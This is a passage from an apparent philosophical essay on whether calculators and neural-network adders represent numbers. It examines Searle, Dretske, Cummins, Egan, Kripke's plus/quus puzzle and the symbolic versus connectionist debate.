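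In a 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle went further and argued that even syntax depends on people. A voltage counts as a 1 only because somebody treats it that way. By the textbook definition of computation, he said, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules matched the program's structure. He granted that a stricter definition that took account of causes might exclude the wall, but said somebody would still have to assign the computation to the machine. Similarly, he argued, people might find a chair-shaped rock, but it functions as a chair only for those who sit on it. Dewhurst also holds that the physical facts don't make a gate an AND gate, but still thinks the gate computes.

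### Dretske on symbols that matter to the machine

The philosopher Fred Dretske also denied that calculators add, but for a different reason. In *Machines and the Mental* (1985), he held that computers have no access to the things their symbols stand for. He argued that if the symbols have no meaning "independent of our communicative intentions and purposes", then what they mean to us "must be irrelevant to assessing what the machine is doing".

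In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) applied this to arithmetic. He distinguished what an agent does with an instrument from what the instrument does. A shopper adds up a bill with a calculator, but the calculator only manipulates electrical impulses to which people have assigned numerical meanings. He argued that a system can process numerical information only if its symbols are relevant to the system itself. A calculator's symbols are relevant only to its users, so on his view it doesn't add.

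Swapping the labels on the half-adder changes what people say it computes but not what it does. The meaning of the total does affect the shopper, who may put something back after reading it as pounds rather than pence.

It is harder to say what would make a symbol matter to a machine. In the 1985 paper, Dretske required that some of a system's symbols be actual signs of the conditions they stand for. A person's word "dog" is about dogs partly because seeing or hearing a dog can prompt it. A computer that stores the sentence "dogs are animals" usually has no such connection to dogs, and a pocket calculator has even less contact with the world.

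### Hauser's reply

In *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?*, Hauser (1993) argues that calculating is thinking, that his pocket calculator, Cal, calculates, and that Cal therefore thinks. Most people reject the conclusion, so they must reject a premise. Hauser considers the usual objections and asks whether people would pass the tests used to exclude Cal.

If real calculating requires consciousness, nobody can verify that anyone but themselves calculates. If it requires free will, nobody can verify that other people calculate either, and people may not have free will in the strong sense that would exclude Cal. A third suggestion is that calculating requires many other mental abilities. Hauser imagines a laptop that adds by the same procedure as Cal, and it seems odd to say that only the laptop calculates because it can also do other things.

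Hauser takes Dretske's objection more seriously. He points out that people blind from birth can use colour words meaningfully, and that Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, understood the books she wrote. The demand for a causal connection is even stranger for numbers, which nobody can see or touch. At most, Dretske could reasonably require that a system be able to apply its numerals by counting things. Someone cut off from all outside sensation could still count their own breaths, so Hauser concludes that a calculator able to count its key presses, or the repetitions of its own loops, would have enough contact with the world to mean numbers by its numerals.

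The computer scientist William Rapaport replied to an earlier version of the paper at a colloquium in 1991, and Hauser and Rapaport (2005) collects the exchange under the same title. Rapaport objects that an ordinary pocket calculator can't count its key presses. He suggests that Cal links numerals to numbers, because the keys and display are numerals and the data structures inside are numbers. He concedes that the data structures are arguably numerals as well, but thinks this doesn't matter. It would matter a great deal to Searle, because it would leave Cal with nothing but more symbols.

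Rapaport agrees that Cal thinks, but only in the weak sense of having at least one mental ability. He also asks how simple a calculator could be. One of his simplest examples, which he credits to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, is a card that has the sum 2 + 3 written on its front and the answer, 5, on its back. He suspects the boundary lies between devices that run programs and things like the card or a book of tables. Hauser replies that even the weak claim is worth making, because Searle and Dretske both deny it.

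Hauser's strategy works well against the appeals to consciousness and free will, but less well against Dretske's 1986 argument. A calculator that counted key presses would have symbols that were signs of something, but it would lose nothing by miscounting, so it is hard to see how the count would matter to it. When Hauser says that Cal obviously calculates, he relies on the way of talking that Searle compares to saying a door knows when to open.

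For Hauser, a device calculates if a person could follow its procedure by hand and would be calculating if they did, even if people don't usually add that way. A small neural adder passes this test as easily as a chip, since a person could work through its weights with a pencil. That person would certainly be calculating something, but the test doesn't settle the original question of whether the procedure is adding 2 and 3 or only multiplying weights by activations.

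### Dennett's coin machine

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, accepts that a calculator's content is borrowed and argues that human content is too. He asks what makes a state a mistake, using the example of a vending machine he calls a "two-bitser". Dewhurst took this example from Dennett for his case against the received view.

The machine sometimes accepts worthless metal slugs as well as quarters. Accepting a slug is a mistake only because the owners want quarters. In Panama, where the owners want quarter-balboas, accepting an American quarter is also a mistake. Dennett says that if the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose the machine because it could detect quarter-balboas, its accepting state means "quarter-balboa" from the first coin. If the machine arrived in Panama by accident, that state means nothing at first, but it gains a meaning once somebody puts the machine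 to use.

Few philosophers object to saying this about vending machines, but Dennett's opponents think people are different. Suppose a man is taken without his knowledge to a planet whose animals look just like horses but aren't. They hold that when he sees one, there is a fact about whether he believes he is seeing a horse, and that this fact doesn't depend on anyone's purposes.

Dennett answers with another story, in which someone who wants to see the year 2401 hibernates inside a robot. For about four centuries, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger and bargain with rival robots. It makes its own plans, and may adopt goals that its owner would hate. Those who think that no artefact can have original content must say that all of the robot's content comes from its owner. But the biologist Richard Dawkins describes people as survival machines that natural selection built to preserve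 their genes. Dennett concludes that if the robot's content comes from its owner, ours comes from our genes in the same way.

He acknowledges that this is awkward, since genes don't intend anything and natural selection has no foresight. He answers that selection can still favour a design for one reason over another. It favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because of the rhythm they make. When the evidence supports two accounts of what something is for equally well, he thinks no deeper fact settles which is right.

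The argument may prove something other than what Dennett wants, namely that content can begin in a process with no mind behind it. Natural selection doesn't interpret anything, so if it alone gave human thoughts their content, that content would be original. It would then be harder to rule out that training gives content to a network. In a letter that Dennett quotes, Dretske allowed that an artefact could acquire original content by learning, though it couldn't start out with any. His later theory of function gives learning a central place.

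Some philosophers would drop the distinction between original and borrowed content. Cole, in *Against Derived Intentionality*, opposes the category of borrowed content. Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, replies to Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who define cognition as the processing of representations with original content. Adams and Aizawa concede that original and borrowed content differ only in how a thing comes to have them, and Menary concludes that the distinction isn't important for cognition. If that is right, the "5" on a display is about five just as fully as a shopper's thought is, although people's habits of reading would still be what connects the display to the number.

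Bourget (2010) argues in *Consciousness is underived intentionality* that only conscious states have original content, meaning content that isn't derived from anything else. On this view, a calculator that wasn't conscious would have no original content, however it was built.

### States that nobody meant anything by

Suppose someone replaces a calculator's chip with a neural network that adds. The keys and display keep their meaning because the same people still read them the same way. If makers and users supply the meaning, how the calculator is built makes no difference to what it represents as a whole.

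Whether a calculator is a conventional program or a neural network does seem to make a difference to what its internal states represent on this view. A programmer who names a variable `total` intends it to hold a total, and still does after renaming it `x7`. A chip's designer likewise intends a particular wire to transmit the carry, but the people who train a network don't intend any of its hidden units to represent anything. Searle located a computer's content in the minds of its programmers and users, but nobody programmed the hidden units and users don't know they are there.

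Programs and networks do not differ as sharply as this suggests. A compiler may turn "multiply the price by 10" into instructions that multiply it by 8 and by 2 and add the results, even though the programmer never thought about eight times the price. Conversely, a designer who sets a network's weights by hand may well have a job in mind for each unit.

The simplest answer about the states that nobody had in mind is that they have no content. Suppose a designer builds the counting half-adder by hand, intending *q* as the carry, and a training run happens to produce an exact copy. On this answer, the designer's *q* represents the carry and the copy's *q* represents nothing, though no test could tell the two devices apart. That is odd, but people accept something similar about numerals, since a curve that the wind leaves in the sand isn't a 5 even if it looks like one.

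The bigger problem is that the same explanation works equally well for both devices. If someone forces *q* to 0 in either one, it answers 1 + 1 with a digit of 2 and no carry, and we can explain the fault by saying "it lost the carry." If that explanation requires *q* to be about the carry, then the copy's *q* must be about it too. If it doesn't, the designer's intention doesn't help explain how the hand-built device works. Dretske would accept the second option, but then the two devices differ only in what someone once intended.

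Searle's claim that people assign computations to physical systems seems to suggest that the copy's *q* gets its content later, from a researcher who notices that it is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1 and calls it the carry. But researchers regularly test their readings and give some of them up, and no reading could be wrong if it created the content it described. Researchers can also disagree. In the difference network, one might say that *w* represents the sum of the inputs, while another regards it as only a term in the formula for the carry, (*w* − *u* − *v*)/2.

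Shoppers give a display content by relying on it to pay their bills, whereas a researcher may only describe a unit. If an engineer wired a lamp to *q* and people used the lamp to spot carries, *q* would acquire borrowed content in the same way as the display. But the adder works just as well without the lamp, so this content can't explain how it adds.

The remaining possibility is that hidden units get their content from the purpose of the whole device. Its trainers wanted an adder, and the units help it add. This is the view's most promising answer because it doesn't require anyone to have thought about any particular unit. The trainers' purpose also determines whether the device is for computing *a* + *b* or *a* + *b* + 1, which the circuit alone does not.

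But the counting network and the difference network are both for adding, and their hidden units do different jobs. Nobody could work out from that shared purpose that *q* is about the carry or that *u* isn't. If being part of an adder were enough to give a unit content, the spare unit that no output depends on would have content too. To exclude the spare unit and to tell *q* from *u*, a defender of the view has to look at what each unit does in the network. Makers and users would then fix what the keys and the display mean, but much of what the states in between are about would depend on the device's internal organisation.

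## The view that a calculator represents numbers because it adds

If makers and users give a calculator its meaning, it counts as adding because people read its displays as numbers. Robert Cummins (1989) reverses this explanation in *Interpretational Semantics*, a chapter of his book *Meaning and Mental Representation*. He accepts that people can explain why a machine adds by saying that it represents numbers, but he thinks it is more important that "it represents numbers because it adds".

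### From key presses to sums

A machine can't act on numbers themselves, but it can change its display when someone presses its keys. Cummins uses *g* for the function that pairs each sequence of key presses with the display that follows. He says the machine "satisfies" *g* because the things *g* relates are states of the machine. A mousetrap likewise satisfies a function that pairs being tripped with snapping shut.

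To get from *g* to addition, he brings in an interpretation *I*, which assigns numbers to key presses and displays. The machine "instantiates" addition if there is an interpretation for which

*g*(*x*) = *y* exactly when +(*I*(*x*)) = *I*(*y*).

For example, let *x* be the sequence clear, 2, plus, 3, equals. Then *I*(*x*) is the pair of numbers two and three, and + takes that pair to five. The display *y* that follows is "5", and *I*(*y*) is also five, so the two sides agree.

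Cummins pictures this as London's Tower Bridge. The road at the bottom is *g*, which runs from key presses to a display, and the walkway high above it is addition, which runs from a pair of numbers to their sum. The towers are the interpretation. Someone starting at the bottom of the first tower can cross by the road and then climb, or climb first and then cross by the walkway. If the machine adds, both routes lead to the same number. Cummins holds that this match is all there is to the machine's representing numbers, and that the interpretation exists even if nobody has thought of it.

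Cummins argues that what a display means in the system can differ from its ordinary meaning. Suppose a repairer crosses some wires, so that the display shows 8 where it used to show 5, and 5 where it used to show 8. Pressing 2 + 3 now gives "8". A shopper would read that as eight. But the machine adds under an interpretation that takes a displayed "8" as five, so "8" means five in the system. Cummins points out that people would call such a display scrambled, or say that someone had mislabelled the buttons. He thinks these complaints make sense only if the machine's states have meanings of their own that the labels can fail to match.

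Someone who thinks a device's meaning comes from its makers could reply that the display is scrambled because it no longer shows what its designer intended. This reply works less well for another of Cummins's examples. An archaeologist digs up a device that old documents describe as an adding machine, but has no idea how to enter numbers or read the results. The documents record what the makers wanted, but to find out which states stand for which numbers, the archaeologist has to look for an interpretation under which the machine's movements are sums.

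Cummins also distinguishes what a state represents from what someone means it to represent. If a bridge-playing program fails badly, the programmer can say only that a data structure was meant to represent the opponent's hand. Success comes in degrees, so representation does too. On this account, a trained four-bit adder that gets one sum wrong represents numbers almost as well as a perfect one. A network that has lost 98% of its correct answers hardly represents sums at all, whatever its trainers intended.

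### The same keys and display, different insides

Cummins's condition involves only *g* and *I*. If a chip and a neural network respond to the same key presses with the same displays, any interpretation that makes one an adder also makes the other an adder. They therefore represent the same numbers at their keys and displays, whether they were programmed or trained.

Calculators that add can still differ inside, and Cummins distinguishes computing a function from merely satisfying it. A recipe for hollandaise sauce breaks a job that a cook can't do directly into steps that they can, such as adding three eggs to a bowl. A machine that computes a function *g* likewise goes through simpler steps, each of which it merely satisfies, and each step causes the next. Cummins says that an interpretation of the whole computation has to cover these steps too, so an intermediate state represents the result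 of the step that produced it.

In the counting half-adder, *p* represents how many of the two input bits are 1, and *q* represents the carry. In the difference half-adder, *u* represents how far *a* exceeds *b*, and no single unit represents the carry. A device that looked up every answer in a stored table would have no intermediate results to represent. Applying this view to a large trained network requires knowing the network's steps. They are difficult to identify, partly because one network can fit many algorithms if the rules for matching them are loose enough.

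On this account, a designer's *q* and an exact copy produced by training both represent the carry, because both compute it. This avoids the odd result that the designer's *q* represents the carry while the trained copy represents nothing. But the account also seems to imply that the spare unit, which copies *q* and affects nothing, represents the carry, since the step leading to that unit computes the carry too. Cummins could hardly exclude the unit by saying that no later step in the machine uses it, because no later step uses the display either.

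### An adder that multiplies

Suppose someone reads every numeral *n* on the keys and display as standing for 2ⁿ. Pressing 3 + 4 gives 7. On this reading, the keys stand for 8 and 16, and the display stands for their product, 128. This works for every sum, because 2ᵃ × 2ᵇ = 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ. The calculator therefore meets Cummins's condition with multiplication in place of addition.

Cummins thinks it would be unacceptable if every adding machine were automatically a multiplying machine, since building calculators that multiply was an achievement in its own right. He discusses a cruder case than this one, in which someone reads "4" as four after 2 + 2, because 2 × 2 = 4, but as three after 1 + 3, because 1 × 3 = 3. He calls this cheating, because the interpreter does the multiplication and ignores the display. He adds that a good interpretation should preserve structure, and addition and multiplication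 over all the numbers have different structures. Multiplying any number by zero gives zero, but there is no number that gives the same sum whatever it is added to.

The powers of two pass both tests. Each numeral has a single reading, and zero is not a power of two. To exclude such cases, Cummins requires that an interpretation be "direct", meaning that the computation happens in the system and not in the interpretation. He says an adder doesn't compute 2π(*x* + *y*), for instance, because someone would still have to multiply the answer by 2π. He admits he doesn't know how to define directness. He also doesn't want to rule out machines that add in base 3, though converting their numerals might be as hard for most people as adding.

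It isn't clear that the powers of two are indirect in any sense that matters. In binary, 2ⁿ is a 1 followed by *n* zeros. Ordinary processors also rely on this reading. They usually store numbers with fractional parts in floating point, a format that includes a power of two, and when they multiply two such numbers, a small adder adds the exponents.

The steps inside the adder also fit the reading of it as a multiplier, because every step of the addition is then a correct step of a multiplication. In a binary adder, the columns are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8, and a carry happens when two 1s make a 2 or two 2s make a 4. If we read the machine as a multiplier, the columns stand for factors of 2, 4, 16 and 256, and a carry happens when 2 × 2 makes 4 or 4 × 4 makes 16.

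Cummins has another answer that doesn't depend on directness. He says that a machine's state represents something only relative to a function the machine simulates. The display "7" would represent seven relative to addition and 128 relative to multiplication. He thinks extra readings are harmless because they don't undermine the usual explanation of how the machine adds. But he wants to exclude some of them, such as one based on a function that is like addition except that Richard Nixon takes the place of five. He calls this function "cooked up", but concedes that he has no general account of what is wrong with it.

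If Cummins is right about this, a calculator represents five only under a particular reading of its keys and display. But the other possible readings don't distinguish the chip from the network, because any reading that fits the keys and display of one also fits those of the other.

### Egan's mathematical content

Frances Egan uses a version of the Tower Bridge picture to argue that cognitive science needs very little content. *How to think about mental content* (Egan 2013) distinguishes mathematical content from cognitive content. A mechanism's mathematical content consists of the arguments and values of the function it computes. Its cognitive content is what people say it represents in the world, such as the edge of a table.

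One of Egan's examples is a theory of reaching in which part of the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target. The mathematical contents are two vectors and their difference, and a sailor could do the same subtraction to plot a course. Egan says the theory itself has to specify the function, the steps that compute it, how the brain carries them out, and the facts about the surroundings that explain why subtracting these vectors gets a hand to a cup. She calls the claim that the brain represents the cup's position an "intentional gloss", which helps people see that the theory has explained what they wanted to know.

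For a calculator, this means that 20, 3 and 23 are mathematical contents, while the price of a meal, the tip and the total are gloss.

*Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan's summary of her 2025 book, describes the mapping from physical states to numbers as a compact way of characterising how the causes in an adding system are organised. She does not think that mathematical content is a further fact about the mechanism, and she sees "little point in asking whether the structures really represent specific vectors". If the same goes for calculators, there is little point in asking whether their states really represent numbers, so long as the description captures how they work.

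### Facchin's objections

In *Troubles with mathematical contents*, the philosopher Marco Facchin argues that mathematical content has the same faults as the kinds of content Egan wanted to do without. He describes a device that adds numbers from 1 to 9, but that people could equally read as relating American presidents, numbered in order of office. Where one person sees 7 + 9 = 16, another would see Jackson and Harrison mapped to Lincoln. Facchin sees no principled way to choose between these readings. Even when the function is settled, he says, its contents may not be. A component that turns each of two voltages into the other may compute logical negation, but that doesn't determine which voltage stands for "true".

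In her book, Egan replies that such deviant readings explain nothing. That answers the presidents example well, because the only way to work out that Jackson and Harrison lead to Lincoln is to add 7 and 9. It works less well for relabelled gates. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, imagines the same gate in two robot arms. In one, a high input voltage signals pressure on one side of the gripping surface, and the gate's output is high when there is pressure on either side. In the other, a low voltage signals pressure, and the output is low only when there is pressure on both sides. "Or" explains the first arm's movements and "and" explains the second's, though the gate is the same. Shagrir concludes that something outside the gate determines which function it computes, and suggests that this is what the voltages represent in the world.

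Egan could answer that the outside facts are only causal, such as whether pressing the sensor raises or lowers the voltage. Her theory already includes such facts. But she also says that the mathematical description of a mechanism doesn't depend on its surroundings, and she would have to give up that claim for gates.

Facchin also suspects that the view is circular. Egan says that describing a mechanism as computing a function just is treating its inputs and outputs as representing the function's arguments and values. Facchin argues that if the mechanism represents numbers because it computes, it can't also compute because it represents numbers. Cummins avoids the circle by treating computing as more basic than representing, but this requires an account of which objects compute. Facchin warns that on the simplest accounts everything does. We could group all the states of a stone into a single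 state that always leads to itself, and the stone would then compute a trivial function and so represent something. Egan can reply that "computes" and "represents" describe the same causal organisation, so neither has to explain the other. She can also reply that nobody has any use for describing the stone in this way. This makes content depend on what people want to explain, which she accepts.

Facchin's last objection comes from image classifiers, neural networks that assign labels to pictures. Tiny changes to a picture can make a classifier give the wrong label with high confidence, and other classifiers with different weights often mislabel the same altered picture. Facchin argues that mathematical content can't explain why they share the error, because the numbers inside them are different. Researchers' explanations mention features of the things pictured, which Egan would call gloss.

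He says we already know what function these networks compute, namely one from pictures to probabilities for each label, but that describes only a type of function. Knowing that a calculator adds lets us predict what it will show for 68 + 57, whereas knowing that a network assigns probabilities to labels doesn't tell us what it will call a given picture. If two classifiers make the same mistakes, the functions they compute are alike in that respect, whatever their weights. So the example doesn't show that a full description of the function would leave the shared mistakes unexplained. Nobody can write such a description in a form people understand, whereas addition is unusual in having one that is both complete and short.

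### Plus and quus

Cummins's condition covers every pair of numbers, including pairs that nobody will ever enter. The philosopher Saul Kripke devised a puzzle about such cases. Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein* sets it out using an operation called quus, where *x* quus *y* equals *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. Suppose a person who has only ever added numbers below 57 now answers 125 to 68 + 57. All their past answers fit quus as well as plus. Kripke's sceptic asks what makes it true that they meant plus all along, which would make 125 right, and not quus, which would make the right answer 5.

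The philosopher Philip Goff applies this argument to a calculator that can handle only numbers below 100 (*Can Calculators Add?*, 2021). He moves the threshold in quus from 57 to 100, calls the result "quadding", and argues that there is no fact about whether the calculator is adding or quadding. Every calculator has some limit, so he draws the same conclusion about all of them.

If the keypad accepts only two-digit numbers, plus and quus agree on all 10,000 pairs that anyone could enter. We can then say that the calculator computes the part the two functions share, and this description seems complete. A calculator that accepts larger numbers but never receives any is a harder case.

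Several commenters on Goff's post and on Feser's *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012) thought that an engineer could settle whether a calculator adds by opening the case. Suppose the engineer finds a row of identical adding units, one for each column, which pass carries to the left. The third unit works like the first two, so 130 + 45 should give 175. To show 5 instead, the machine would need an extra part that detected large numbers, and it has none. But if the engineer finds a stored table of 10,000 sums, nothing in it indicates whether the next entry would be 175 or 5.

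Opening the case may also show that the machine does neither. One of Feser's readers noted that a typical computer would fail this test for addition because its numbers eventually wrap around. The eight-bit adder, for example, gives 2 for 251 + 7.

Not every adder has a limit of this kind. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, draws on a 1984 lecture in which Kripke explained that machines with a fixed amount of memory can add but can't multiply. An adder that receives one pair of digits at a time, starting from the right, only has to remember whether it is carrying a 1. It can therefore add numbers of any length, so Goff's argument doesn't apply to it.

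Kripke answers that any real machine can break down. Gears stick and components melt, so no physical adder would give the right answer to every sum. Adding the condition that the machine doesn't malfunction won't solve the problem, because a machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it should, and what it should do depends on which program it is running. If the program is for quus, then 5 is the correct answer to 130 + 45, and 175 is a fault. Burgess explains that a machine malfunctions only as an implementation of a particular program. People overlook this because they usually know what a machine's designers intended, but they couldn't appeal to designers if the machine had fallen from the sky. Cummins's account has the same difficulty, because he says that the display for the sum would "normally" follow the key presses.

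The engineer can avoid part of the problem by asking what the machine would display if every part kept its present shape and electrical properties. This question doesn't mention addition, and for the row of carrying units the answer is the sum. Most breakdowns also wouldn't turn an adder into a quadder, since a calculator that showed 5 for 130 + 45 because a component had melted might well show 5 for 2 + 2 too. Edward Stabler's *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) also defends the usual account of computing, and argues that a very minor addition to it avoids Kripke's criticisms without circular reasoning.

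Kripke could still ask why the parts' present condition should be the standard, since melting might be a step in some eccentric program. The engineer's test shows what the machine would do if its parts stayed as they are, but not that doing anything else would be a mistake. Egan accepts that calling a device an adder involves some idealisation, because addition covers infinitely many numbers. She could prefer plus to quus on the grounds that scientists describe mechanisms using functions they already understand well. Burgess mentions a bolder reply, inspired by the philosopher David Lewis, that addition is a more natural function than its rivals regardless of anyone's interests, but he finds it hard to believe.

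Both conventional and neural calculators can either carry or look up their answers. A programmer can store a table of sums, and an engineer can link copies of the counting half-adder into a chain that carries. Training can lead a network to memorise its examples or to learn a method that also works for other sums. If looking inside a calculator does give us a reason to say that it adds rather than quadds, the reason is the method it uses, and two conventional calculators, or two neural ones, can use different methods.

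## The view that internal organisation decides what is represented

A calculator's method depends on what it operates on at each step. In the 1970s and 1980s, AI researchers disagreed about whether those items should each stand for something. Symbolic programs operate on symbols for things like prices and elephants, while many neural networks operate on units too fine-grained to stand for such things. If this difference affects content, two adders that agree on all 256 sums could still differ in what their internal states represent, and perhaps in whether those states could have original content. The choice between a program and a network matters more on this view than on any other.

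### Symbols and units

*Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976) sets out the theory behind symbolic programs. A "physical symbol system" contains symbols, which are physical patterns that can combine into larger expressions. *Computer Science as Empirical Enquiry*, a set of notes on Newell and Simon's lecture, quotes two further definitions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out.

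In the line `total = a + b`, the symbol `total` designates a storage location, because the machine can change the contents of that location and later act on them. The whole line designates a process of adding and storing. Numbers fit the definition less well, because no machine can affect the number five, and a machine's behaviour depends on a stored numeral. So this kind of designation, like the look-up in Dietrich's Lisp example, connects symbols with other things inside the machine.

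*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) proposed an alternative to symbolic models of intuition. Connectionism was research that modelled the mind with neural networks. Smolensky used "intuition" to cover perception, fluent speech and most other skilled performance, and distinguished it from conscious rule-following, such as a novice working through instructions. Symbolic models treated intuition as unconscious rule-following, with symbols that mean much the same as ordinary words.

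He suggested instead that the state of the intuitive system at any moment is a list of numbers, one for each unit, and that its knowledge lies in the connection weights. Ordinary concepts correspond to complex patterns over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. He concluded that a complete and exact description is generally feasible only at the level of the units, and that any description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or only approximately true.

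One of his examples is a network that turns English verbs into their past tense. In this network, the word "go" is a large pattern over features of sounds, such as a rounded sound that comes after a front sound and before a back one. Unlike symbols, patterns can be close together or far apart, and their closeness largely determines how the network treats words it wasn't trained on.

Smolensky compared the two levels of description to quantum and classical mechanics, where the second approximates the first. But he thought that when a network models someone consciously following rules, a description in terms of concepts would be reasonably precise and would closely match a symbolic program. Working out a long sum on paper is a clear case of following rules, so his hypothesis gives no strong reason to think that such a description can only be approximate for every network that adds.

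### Chalmers on the level of computation

*Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room* (Chalmers 1992) turned this contrast into an argument about content. Any computing system has computational tokens, the smallest things its rules operate on. It may also have representations, which people interpret as having content. In a Lisp program, an atom (a basic item of data) such as ELEPHANT is both a token and a representation. In a typical neural network, the tokens are single units and connections, while the representations are patterns of activity across many units. Chalmers calls a system symbolic if its computation and representation happen at the same level, and subsymbolic if the computation happens at a lower level.

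A system's hardware doesn't determine whether it is symbolic or subsymbolic, since programs and networks can simulate each other. Chalmers regards a network with one unit for each concept as symbolic. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (written in 1993, published in 2012), he adds that some Turing machines perform subsymbolic computation, even though the Turing machine is the standard abstract model of a conventional computer.

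By this definition, the counting half-adder is a symbolic system, since each of its hidden units stands for something. The difference half-adder is harder to classify, because no single unit stands for the carry. It seems to represent the difference between the inputs symbolically and the carry subsymbolically.

Chalmers supports the distinction with a test that swaps one representation for another. A programmer could relabel ELEPHANT as APPLE throughout a program and it would run as before, because the label only distinguishes one atom from the rest, and nothing in the atom connects it with elephants. But if someone swapped the patterns for "elephant" and "dog" in a network with distributed representations, the network would stop working properly, and changing the weights to compensate would interfere with all its other representations. Chalmers concludes that the specific pattern is "responsible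 for making it represent what it does".

He uses this against Searle's claim that handling symbols can't give them meaning. He points out that neurons also follow physical laws without regard to meaning, yet brains have content. He thinks a narrower version of the claim is more plausible, in which rules for handling things at one level can't give those same things content. The atoms in a Lisp program would then have only borrowed content, while the patterns in a network might have content of their own.

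Chalmers doesn't fully endorse the case against symbolic programs. He thinks their best defence is that symbols may get their content from how they interact, even if each symbol has no internal structure. This defence suits calculators particularly well. On Cummins's account, a numeral represents five because of its place in a system that adds, whatever the numeral is made of.

The exchange test also gives odd results for small networks. In the counting half-adder, the hidden values (*p*, *q*) are (1, 0) when the sum is one and (2, 1) when it is two. Exchanging these two patterns in the hidden layer would make the outputs wrong, but exchanging the two output formulas as well, so that digit = *q* and carry = *p* − 2*q*, would correct them, and 0 + 0 would still give 0. The interference Chalmers describes becomes hard to avoid only when a network has many patterns and relatively few units.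 A representation also doesn't need to be distributed to resist an exchange. If a single unit's activation equals the number it stands for and the activations for one and two are exchanged, no new weight can correct the output without spoiling the output for three.

A more serious problem is that a pattern's resistance to exchange shows that it matters to how the network works, but doesn't show what it represents. However complex the patterns inside a neural adder are, it still computes *a* + *b* + 1 if we read every 0 at its inputs and outputs as 1 and every 1 as 0. Rich internal structure reduces the number of readings that fit a device, as it did for the eight-bit adder, but may still leave more than one.

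Schweizer, in *The Elimination of Meaning in Computational Theories of Mind*, objects more generally that content plays no part in how either kind of system gets from inputs to outputs. A program's rules respond only to the form of its symbols. He says that the content some researchers attribute to clusters of a network's activations likewise plays no part in producing its outputs. He accepts that internal structures may mirror things outside the system, but denies that calling them representations adds anything to the explanation. If he is right, a network's organisation may explain how it adds, but it can't give the network meanings that a program lacks.

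### Symbols made of bits

Chalmers argues that a conventional program always handles the bits in an atom such as ELEPHANT together, so it does not compute at a level below its symbols. If an atom consists of eight bits, any other eight would do just as well. He compares the bits to the letters in the word "chair", which individually contribute nothing to its meaning. By contrast, each unit in a distributed pattern has its own effects.

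This is a good reply about elephants, but it doesn't work for numbers in a calculator. An adder doesn't treat the byte for a number as a block. Each column has its own gates, and so each bit has its own effects. Suppose someone exchanges the bytes for five (00000101) and six (00000110) and leaves the adder alone. To add 5 and 1, the machine now adds 00000110 and 00000001 and returns 00000111, which still stands for seven. Only 128 of the possible ways of pairing bytes with numbers avoid this kind of error. By Chalmers's own test, the numerals in an ordinary chip are more like the patterns in a network than like ELEPHANT. (Some trained networks encode numbers as positions on a circle, and exchanging two of those positions would upset their sums in the same way.)

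If a calculator only finds the row for a pair of numerals in a table and shows the stored result, a programmer could exchange the codes for five and six at the keys, in the display and throughout the table, and it would work exactly as before. So two conventional calculators can give opposite results on the exchange test, depending on whether they work column by column or use a table.

Chalmers could reply that the symbols in the chip are the individual bits. A byte would then be a compound expression, like the Lisp expression `(IS-A CLYDE ELEPHANT)`. He grants that such an expression has internal structure that reflects how its parts combine, but he thinks this isn't enough, because the expression gets most of its meaning from its parts, and nothing in those parts makes them about Clyde or elephants. The reply partly fits the chip, because a high voltage can stand for 0 as easily as for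 1.

But the structure of a binary numeral reveals much more about its number than the structure of a sentence about Clyde reveals about elephants, which is almost nothing. Once the value of each column is fixed, the arrangement of bits determines how the number compares with every other number and what it adds up to with each of them. Some philosophers of mathematics hold that a number is nothing more than its place among the others. If they are right, the numerals in a conventional adder have nearly all the internal structure that Chalmers's view could require.

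### Whether a network merely implements a program

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) defended symbolic theories of the mind. They pointed out that connectionists and symbolic theorists both believe in representations. Smolensky's units also have contents, such as features of sounds, but his theory would "slice them thinner" than theirs. Psychologists who favoured symbols had also analysed words and perceptions into finer features for years.

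Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that any level at which a system's states encode facts about the world is a cognitive level, and that a theory of the mind has to describe the organisation at that level. They argue that units which represent nothing on their own could implement a system of symbols, as transistors do in a conventional computer. Somebody could describe every unit without learning anything new about what the system represented.

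Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument for symbols is that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think one thought can also think certain related ones. *Systematicity redux* sets out the dilemma this creates for network theories. A theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, but one that explains it by implementing a language of symbols is not an alternative to symbolic theories. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reply that researchers had already built networks with structured representations, so structure can't be the main point of disagreement. Fodor and Pylyshyn could accept this and say that those networks implement symbols.

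Addition has its own kind of systematicity. A chip that can add 2 and 3 can normally also add 3 and 2, because a faulty gate would probably spoil many sums at once. Neural networks can fail less systematically. The two neural adders each got only one pair wrong, so unless that pair was a number added to itself, each added the same two numbers correctly in the other order.

Both sides can test a particular network by asking whether it could be redescribed exactly as a symbolic program. Chalmers says that a system is truly subsymbolic only if no such redescription exists, and that otherwise what the units do is an implementation detail. Smolensky says it would be "a genuine defeat" for his research programme if networks turned out to implement symbolic programs that fully account for behaviour in terms of concepts.

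The counting half-adder can be redescribed exactly as a program that counts the 1s, sets a variable called `carry` to 1 if there are two of them, and subtracts twice the carry from the count to get the digit. Each step corresponds to one of the network's formulas. Researchers can also compile a program into a network's weights, in which case the redescription exists before the network does. In such cases, Fodor and Pylyshyn's conclusion seems right, because if the program's `carry` represents the carry, it is hard to see why the network's *q* wouldn't.

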